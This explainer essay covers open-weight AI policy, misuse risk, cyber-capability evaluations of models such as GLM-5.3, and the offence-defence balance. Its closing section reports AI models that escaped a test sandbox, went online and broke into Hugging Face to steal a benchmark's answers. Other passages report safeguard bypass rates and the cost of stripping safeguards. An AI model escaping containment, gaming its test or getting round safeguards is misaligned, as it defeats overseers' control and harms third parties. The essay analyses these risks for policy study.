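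The experiment showed that institutions in different countries can train a model together. But frequent merging favours partners with fast, similar machines, and the countries with most to gain from Tapestry are the least likely to have them. At the end of November, the project was working on its first base model from scratch, a small one due by the end of the year. It does not plan to attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027, and that depends on finding the computing power, data and money. LeCun's prediction that such a collaboration could overtake the closed companies is still untested.

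### Models that nobody can switch off

Activists in authoritarian countries have a more immediate reason to want open weights. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident who uses AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since closed services usually require a credit card from a bank they trust. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these problems, and no company can close her account.

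Gladstein's foundation has supplied AI assistants to dozens of activists, who have used them to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. He concedes that running models locally is "still in the early stages" and that models small enough for a phone cannot power the agents activists need. These projects are therefore stronger evidence that AI helps activists than that downloaded models already protect them. Kimi K3 is far too large for a laptop, and an activist who rents a server to run it has to trust the server's owner, although she can choose a server in a safer country.

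The police can download the same weights as the dissident. Scott warns that governments and companies can use open models to monitor and classify people, and they have the data centres, institutional records and specialists that activists lack. This does not refute Gladstein's argument, because a rich state can build or buy surveillance software whether or not anyone releases weights, while the dissident may have no other safe tool. But the benefit to her depends on small models getting better, because a model that only a large data centre can run helps the government more than it helps her.

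Governments also worry about being cut off. AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or institution to use and adapt AI without depending on a foreign or private supplier. Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the data software company Cloudera, spoke after LeCun at the UN. He said customers can lose control when a supplier raises the price, retires a model or changes the terms, or when a government forbids exports. An institution then discovers that it had only rented permission to use a capability it thought it had bought. Gago's example was the block on Fable and Mythos, which had affected Europeans like him the week before.

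Open weights protect well against this threat, because a foreign supplier cannot withdraw a file already on a country's own machines. They do less to meet the demand for control. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, says in NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future* that you do not really control a model if you do not know where its data came from or why it behaves as it does. Few models would meet this standard; Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

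People who download an open model still need computers to run it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the same meeting that "access is not the same as capability". By his figures, about 75% of the computing power for training AI is in the United States, while 5% is available to countries with a combined population of 5 billion. *How to Build a Sovereign AI Stack* (Sinha, 2026) concludes that no economy can achieve AI sovereignty alone.

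### What stays in the same hands

Critics of corporate power think this imbalance undermines most of the political case for open models. *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that companies use the word "open" loosely, often as marketing, and that even the most open systems would not give everyone equal access to AI. A course page from Aalborg University summarises the paper's three reasons: computing power is concentrated, preparing good data is expensive, and companies have co-opted the idea of openness for their own ends.

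Whittaker had already argued in 2021, in an essay quoted in *AI Infrastructure* (2025), that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from any fundamental scientific breakthrough. If she is right, releasing a finished model does little to change who can build the next one. The AI Now Institute, for which West has co-written reports, added in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the largest technology companies also control the talent and the routes to paying customers. A company that already sells a business its email and document software can add its own AI and raise the price, an advantage that a freely downloadable model lacks even if it is better.

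Scott applied this to the July letter in favour of open weights. Its signatories include Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the market for cloud computing. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open one will probably still pay at least one of these companies. Scott also pointed to the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label data and review disturbing material under non-disclosure agreements. Releasing the weights doesn't give them a share in the model or a say in its use.

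Distribution has since become more concentrated. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, the main place to find models to run on them. Gladstein praises Nvidia for the acquisition because he sees the company as a champion of open models, but it could add to the critics' concerns.

LeCun expects the market to solve much of this. He recalled that in the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies like Sun Microsystems, until cheap hardware and open-source software replaced them. He added that most phones other than the iPhone run an open-source operating system. These examples support his view on cost and choice, but less clearly on power. Amazon and Google built their dominant businesses partly on open-source software, and Google still has much influence over Android phones even though the core of the system is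 open. LeCun's argument about chips is stronger. Running a model takes different hardware from training one, and he sees Nvidia's competitors having some success with chips for running models.

Open release affects power over models and power over infrastructure differently, but people on both sides of this argument treat them as one. Power over a model is the ability to run it, change it, see what people ask it and switch it off. Releasing the weights spreads this power, though mostly to those with the hardware and skill to use it. Power over infrastructure belongs to whoever owns the chips, data centres, cloud services and channels through which people reach AI. A release barely changes this power, and may even increase demand for what these owners provide.

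Power over the rules includes deciding what a model learns, what its licence permits and what the law requires of its users. Someone with a private copy of open weights can ignore the developer's usage policy, and a government will find it harder to enforce its laws against that person. Open weights therefore reduce the rule-makers' control without giving anyone else a say in writing the rules. Tapestry's planned board would spread this power a little, to the organisations that sit on it.

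The structural critics have shown that openness is not enough, but not that it is useless. Scott himself grants that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some independence and make it easier to adapt models to local languages. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), written by a group sympathetic to openness, agrees with Widder and his co-authors that openness alone is no "magic bullet" and argues for investment in public digital infrastructure. The July letter's request for wider access to computing power is in line with this. Scott objects that the public would then be paying to build a market for technology it neither owns nor governs, though whether he is right depends on who owns the machines bought with public money.

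### Public services on a Chinese model

Suppose a mid-sized country wants AI to answer questions about taxes, summarise medical records and help teachers prepare lessons. Its government distrusts American suppliers after the block on Fable and Mythos, so it downloads a Chinese model. This choice is realistic. Students in the Aalborg course consider how Denmark's public sector should judge DeepSeek, and Just Security reports that Chinese open-weight models are spreading and are much harder to contain than physical goods. The benefits to the country depend on where it runs the model.

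| | Closed American service | Chinese weights on the country's own machines | Chinese weights on an American cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who abroad can stop the service | The company or the American government | Nobody, while the machines last | The cloud company or the American government |
| Who handles citizens' requests | The American company | The country | The cloud company, under contract |
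| Who chose the training data | The American company | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer |
| Who decides whether there is a next version | The American company | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer |
| Who has to repair a faulty model | The American company, as far as the contract says | The country | The country |

By running the model on its own machines, the country is safe from a sudden cut-off and keeps its citizens' requests at home. But a Chinese company chose what the model learned, possibly under political constraints. Testers can find out how the model treats a sensitive subject if they think to ask about it, but they are much less likely to find a hidden flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. Fine-tuning helps with language and local law, but Tapestry's experiment with cultural material suggests that it may not change the model's underlying behavior.

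The country also depends on the developer for improvements. If the developer stops releasing weights, or attaches conditions that the government cannot accept, the old model keeps working but gradually falls behind. This is milder than depending on a closed service, which can end overnight. The machines that run the model are a harder problem, because they probably contain American chips, and the US government can restrict the sale of replacements. A government that chose a Chinese model to escape American pressure may therefore still face pressure from the US government, even though it no longer relies on American AI companies.

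The country may also have lost someone to hold responsible. A supplier under contract has to respond when the tax assistant gives thousands of people the wrong advice. The Chinese developer has no obligation to the country, which therefore needs its own engineers to find and fix the fault.

It can limit the risk by building its services so that it can replace the model without rebuilding everything else, which Gago calls a condition for taking part in AI at all. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh is trying something more ambitious. According to IBM (2026), it plans a "Swadeshi", or home-grown, set of models, data and software for public services in Telugu and other regional languages. The set can run in the state's own data centres or on an Indian-controlled cloud. The state's advisers include BharatGen and IBM, an American company.

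## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to fear that the supplier will withdraw it. Neither does a criminal. The main safety argument against open release starts from that fact, and it has four premises:

1. The model gives people real help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.
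2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful tasks.
3. The developer can neither see what people do with their copies nor take the copies back.
4. The harm that the release adds outweighs its benefits.

If all four hold for a particular model, its developer should keep the weights private. The dispute is about how much help the models give and how to count the harm they add. Hardly anyone denies that people can remove safeguards or that nobody can recall a published file.

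### Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, made a limited form of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He testified that a company running its own model can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but loses that control once the model's weights are public. He worried less about the small open models of the time than about where larger ones were heading. His reply to the open-weights letter three years later was consistent with this, since he asked for safety tests rather than a ban.

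Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, objects more broadly. In 2024 he compared releasing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He argues that few criminals or terrorists could afford to train a frontier model, but many could afford to fine-tune one that somebody else has trained and given away. The comparison leaves out the benefits of models, which, unlike nuclear weapons, have ordinary uses such as translating tax forms. The last premise needs an argument because of these uses.

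Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal accepts that open source has served research well. In a July 2024 essay answering objections to AI safety, he argued that this is not enough to justify openly releasing a system capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that governments rather than companies should decide when a system has reached that point.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks they overstate the danger. In October 2023 he wrote on X that they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. LeCun told an alarmed US senator that companies were using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial motive, but that doesn't show its findings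 are wrong. LeCun has a better reply when he argues that models almost never go beyond the textbooks, but he makes an exception for coding. Cyberattacks are therefore the hardest case for him, and they are also the risk researchers have measured most carefully.

### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why the open release of a model cannot be reversed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone finds a similar fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a better one and hope that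 people switch. Bengio is one of the paper's 22 authors, and another works at Hugging Face.

Because a released model cannot be recalled, a developer has good reason to wait if a few months of testing would settle whether it is dangerous. The reason is weaker if the developer would know no more after waiting, because the delay keeps the model from people who would have benefited from it.

Some of the dangers of a published model also shrink over time. Software companies fix the flaws that a particular model can find, so a hacking model from 2026 should be much less useful against the software of 2029. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way, so being unable to recall a model matters more for biological weapons than for computer intrusions.

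### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed that researchers estimate *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Under this framework, a researcher names a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and describes existing defences. The researcher then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and his colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. A typical study showed that a model would produce dangerous instructions, but did not check whether people could already find them with a search engine.

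Marginal risk is a difference between two expectations:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

In an example with invented numbers, criminals attempt a certain kind of break-in 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim a million dollars. A developer is considering whether to publish a model that would raise the success rate to 5% and tempt more people to try.

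| | Harm without the release | Harm with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable is public | 1,000 attempts × 2% × $1 million = $20 million | 1,500 × 5% × $1 million = $75 million | $55 million a year |
| A comparable model is already public | 1,400 × 5% × $1 million = $70 million | 1,500 × 5% × $1 million = $75 million | $5 million a year |

The model and the total harm after its release are the same in both rows. If the release would bring $30 million a year in benefits, the developer should withhold the model in the first row. In the second row, the release looks justified if the benefits are still that large, but they may be smaller because the model that is already public will have supplied some of them.

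If a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model six months later, the first developer's release adds only roughly half a year of harm, or $27.5 million, instead of $55 million every year. It also adds only half a year of benefit.

Applying this test one release at a time can miss harm that builds up across releases. Annual harm could rise from $20 million to $75 million through eleven releases that add $5 million each, and each of the eleven developers could truthfully say that its model made little difference. Comparing a model with what is already public is the right way to judge one company's decision, but a government considering a rule for all companies should compare the world in which they all release with the world in which none do.

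The baseline also includes the harm that criminals do with closed models, because an open release doesn't add that harm. Criminals can trick a closed model into helping them or buy access through someone else's account.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came behind only those two at exploiting them.

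Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and do not plan to lift that requirement after two weeks.

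On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking skills. Everything ran in isolated environments against targets set up for the tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, collected the main figures:

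- In 410 attempts to build a complete exploit (a working attack) for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times.
- On 100 tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, scored zero, as did Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.
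- One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Chance alone could explain the differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in samples of this size. Both models failed most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

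Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restraints altogether at about $1,200. The report concluded that these lax safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do, but granted that defenders could also benefit from the model.

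Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so the comparison of safeguards also promotes its own products. But other testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

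### The missing catastrophe

Critics have mostly questioned the conclusions drawn from these measurements, not the measurements themselves. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped build open models, argued on 6 October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He said GLM-5.3 was about as capable and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, contrasted this argument with Anthropic's warning and also knew of no serious attack publicly traced to the model.

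Lambert expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of disaster. He said the people raising the alarm had made a falsifiable prediction that was about to fail.

Programmers then saw a run of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also revisited statements from April, when a podcast host had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos, while Anthropic had written only that the fallout "could be severe". Lambert's early evidence counts heavily against the host's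 prediction but hardly at all against Anthropic's.

One month was also a short trial, because attackers need time to build a model into their operations and victims often discover break-ins late. In addition, an investigator who finds malicious code usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. In an experiment described in Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn such fixes into attacks. The model produced working attacks against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing each. An attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user visited a web page.

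However, setting up and refining the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Chrome produced nothing. A criminal would still have had to lure people to the page and make money from what it stole. But the setup is a one-time cost, and the next attacker may not have to pay all of it again.

Ament and colleagues also found that neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused their requests, which they presented as a security exercise. Since most people rent large models instead of running them at home, hosting companies could in principle do some of the monitoring that the original developer can't, but they did not do it in this test.

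The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on what was already public when it came out. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the harder of Anthropic's two tests, which suggests that the new model added a good deal. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in early November, and early figures suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Only that improvement would count towards Kimi K3.1 Pro's marginal risk, because attackers already had GLM-5.3.

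### How far open models trail closed ones

If companies keep their best models closed, defenders with access to them get time to prepare before attackers can download something similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this period at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

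The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could manage to others that require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

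The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

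The models differed more in price than in skill. A full run through the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with a closed model, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was clearly worse at this test.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February in hacking skills, but that its overall ability was closer to that of one from December 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on an index that Epoch AI compiles. Anthropic's exploit tests imply a gap of less than five months between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. The estimates vary as much with the test as with the date, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still narrowing.

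They also count from the day a closed model came out. A laboratory may have used the model internally for months before that, which would make the real gap longer.

Both sides can use these numbers. A gap of several months gives software companies time to fix thousands of flaws, and Anthropic says that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. But if someone else will publish a comparable model within half a year, a company that withholds its weights only postpones the danger. To do more than postpone it, the company would need its competitors, including those in other countries, to withhold theirs too.

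### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of hacking increased in October 2026, and Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal article about the strain on specialists who respond to cyberattacks. Neither fact shows how many attackers used AI or whether those who did used open models.

Misuse of closed models is better documented. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its own models by suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and political activists. It tried to measure how much harm AI had added, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. This is close to the measurement Kapoor and his colleagues had asked for. Anthropic concluded that AI's help with the other stages of an attack was a more pronounced danger than its ability to write exploits in bulk.

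These cases show that keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse, but it does let the developer detect and report it. Anthropic could write the report only because it keeps records of what its customers ask, and no one has equivalent records for GLM-5.3. Researchers will therefore tend to find more documented misuse of closed models even if criminals prefer open ones, so a lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that an open model is harmless.

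The clearest harm from open models so far is their use to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images. This harm does not require a frontier model, and no developer can withdraw the generators that people already have.

For biological weapons, the evidence is much thinner and the possible harm much greater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This falls well short of showing that the models would have helped. Governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lead to measures that do not work, while waiting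 for proof may leave people exposed. Open release makes waiting riskier, because the proof might come from an attack with a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers cannot yet build safeguards that stay in place whatever people do to a model's weights. If they could, the argument against release would lose much of its force. Thousands of open-weight language models already in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an October article in MIT Technology Review. Casper and colleagues doubt that any method ever will, since enough further training can undo any safeguard. They think the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards so laborious that most people give up.

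The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training small models. The models resisted deliberate retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

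These models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best where the information is hard to find, and less where LeCun is right that it is already in the library. Other researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests.

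Filtering the training data is least promising as a way to prevent hacking. A model that has never read about security flaws cannot exploit them, but it also cannot find and repair them, which is why many people download these models.

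## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

A model that can find security flaws can help programmers fix them and criminals exploit them. Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, and have applied the concept to machine guns and cyber-weapons. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended it to knowledge, and asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes.

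### Shevlane and Dafoe's test

They wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security custom of warning a flaw's maker before the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who copied the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held for AI. Their test comes down to four questions:

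1. Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other?
2. Can attackers use it, or do they also need money, equipment and skills that the publication does not supply?
3. Does it tell defenders something new, and will more people work on a solution as a result?
4. Does a solution exist, and how quickly and cheaply can it reach everyone who needs it?

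The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it. Model weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. This group includes many criminals, but also most hospitals and small software companies, so knowing who can use a publication and who could have produced it is not enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more.

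Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is a stricter test than asking how much risk a single release adds. Their test covers only security, so a publication can fail it and still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

### A flaw in an operating system

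In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. An attacker could use the flaw to take complete control of any machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. A researcher who found the same flaw would have to decide whether to publish the details.

Attackers could probably have found the FreeBSD flaw without the researcher's help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the faulty code to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, and all eight found the flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing security system. He had also made the task much easier by picking out the right code in advance. AISLE's *System Over Model* addresses the second objection with a simple program that searches a whole codebase. In repeated tests, the program found the flaw using equally small models.

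Turning the flaw into an attack is harder. The full attack did not fit into the space the flaw provided, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 separate requests. None of the cheap models proposed this, though several proposed other methods, which Fort did not test. Publishing a finished attack would therefore help unskilled criminals far more than publishing a description of the flaw.

Defenders gain a lot from the description because FreeBSD's maintainers can correct the code once they know where the mistake is. Their correction removes the flaw completely, and they can send it to users over the internet. So the researcher should tell the maintainers privately, give them time to prepare an update, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe reached the same conclusion about software flaws in general.

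However, they assumed that programmers could keep up with the flaws being found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with Mythos Preview, shows that this has become harder. By 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. That count is probably too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and much of the usual 90-day waiting period still remained. But Anthropic concluded that checking and fixing flaws now limits progress on security more than finding them does.

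Giving everyone a model that is better at finding software flaws helps attackers first when flaws are easy to find and slow to fix. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while the maintainers have to work through the whole list. Three industry groups concluded in a joint report, which CyberScoop cited in June, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. In the longer run the advantage could shift to defenders, because developers can use the same models to catch mistakes before they ship software. The balance therefore depends on timing, and delaying a model's release by a few months may help more than it would if the balance were fixed.

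### A pathogen

If a biologist discovers how to make a virus more dangerous, publishing the discovery might help attackers, few of whom could have made it themselves. Most still could not use it, because growing and spreading a virus takes equipment, practice and patience. AI could weaken this obstacle. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that models might guide an ordinary person through a long laboratory process, as technical support guides someone with a broken computer. He reported that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic sells closed models, and its tests measured help with parts of the work, not attacks.

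Defenders seem much worse off here than in the FreeBSD case. There may be no solution, as there is still no vaccine against HIV. Even if scientists develop a vaccine, somebody has to manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it, while the virus spreads on its own. Knowing the danger in advance gives vaccine researchers a head start, but they cannot update the human immune system overnight. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the biologist should probably share the details only with people working on treatments, or with nobody.

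Governments could reduce attackers' advantage in biology by requiring suppliers of genetic material to check their orders. Many would-be attackers need to order this material, so compulsory checks would make published knowledge less dangerous even without a new vaccine. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports compulsory checks, but only as an addition to safeguards on models. He also concedes that many violent people may lack the patience for a biological attack, though he thinks it would be reckless to rely on that.

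Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be harder to fix than a software flaw, as a biological virus is, because it exploits ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and few people would want to lose that trust. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

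### The letter and Amodei's reply

The signatories of the July 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft argue that openness helps defenders. They say attackers already have advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond, and that many teams will find more flaws than a few. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, so relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". Three days after the letter appeared, 37 companies, including some of its signatories, founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote the same cause, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

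In his post for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

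The signatories could be right about software and Amodei about biology, because the two sides are partly discussing different dangers. The letter's argument about defence concerns cyberattacks, and Amodei himself wrote in January that there was "at least some hope" of defence keeping up with attack in that area. The signatories don't explain how open weights would help against a virus.

But one general-purpose model can have both abilities, and its developer has to release or withhold them together. Filtering biology out of the training data might separate them. A model that knows a lot about software and very little about virology would give the signatories most of what they want and partly answer Amodei, though biologists would lose a useful tool.

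Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Tests can show whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work or breaks into a simulated network. But the balance also depends on how soon hospitals will install updates and whether suppliers will check their orders, which tests of a model cannot show.

### Source code and model weights

The letter's signatories rely heavily on the example of open-source software, which they say has proved that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Peter Swire, a legal scholar whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, explained in 2004 why this can be true. Hackers tend to find flaws in software even when the owner keeps the code secret, so publishing the code helps them little, and it brings in programmers who can repair it. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders would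 have little to teach it.

The first part of this comparison fits model weights poorly. A programmer can read source code, find the line that causes a problem and explain why it is wrong, but nobody can read Kimi K3's weights that way. Researchers can run the model and learn something about what it is doing by studying its internal calculations. If it gives dangerous advice, though, they will rarely find a single number to correct. The usual remedy is more training, which can introduce new faults.

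Repairs also reach users of software and users of models differently. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a corrected version, most users want it because the flaw puts their own machines at risk. Old copies stay in use through neglect. But someone who downloads a model to write attack code will deliberately keep the old version if the developer publishes one with better safeguards. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but the comparison with software understates the difficulty.

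The comparison works better for people who want to protect themselves from the model they use. With an open-weight model, a bank can test the exact file it will run, keep customers' data on its own machines and be sure no supplier will change the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, which is plausible for such a bank. It does not follow that releasing the model makes other people safer, the claim Amodei disputes.

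### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, disclosed on 16 July 2026, was an unusually direct test of the letter's argument about defenders. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems through a malicious dataset. The agent had stolen credentials and reached a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind it.

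Hugging Face's staff needed AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried other companies' leading models, which meant submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems.

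Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the attackers had been its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills on a test called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to take the test's answers from its database.

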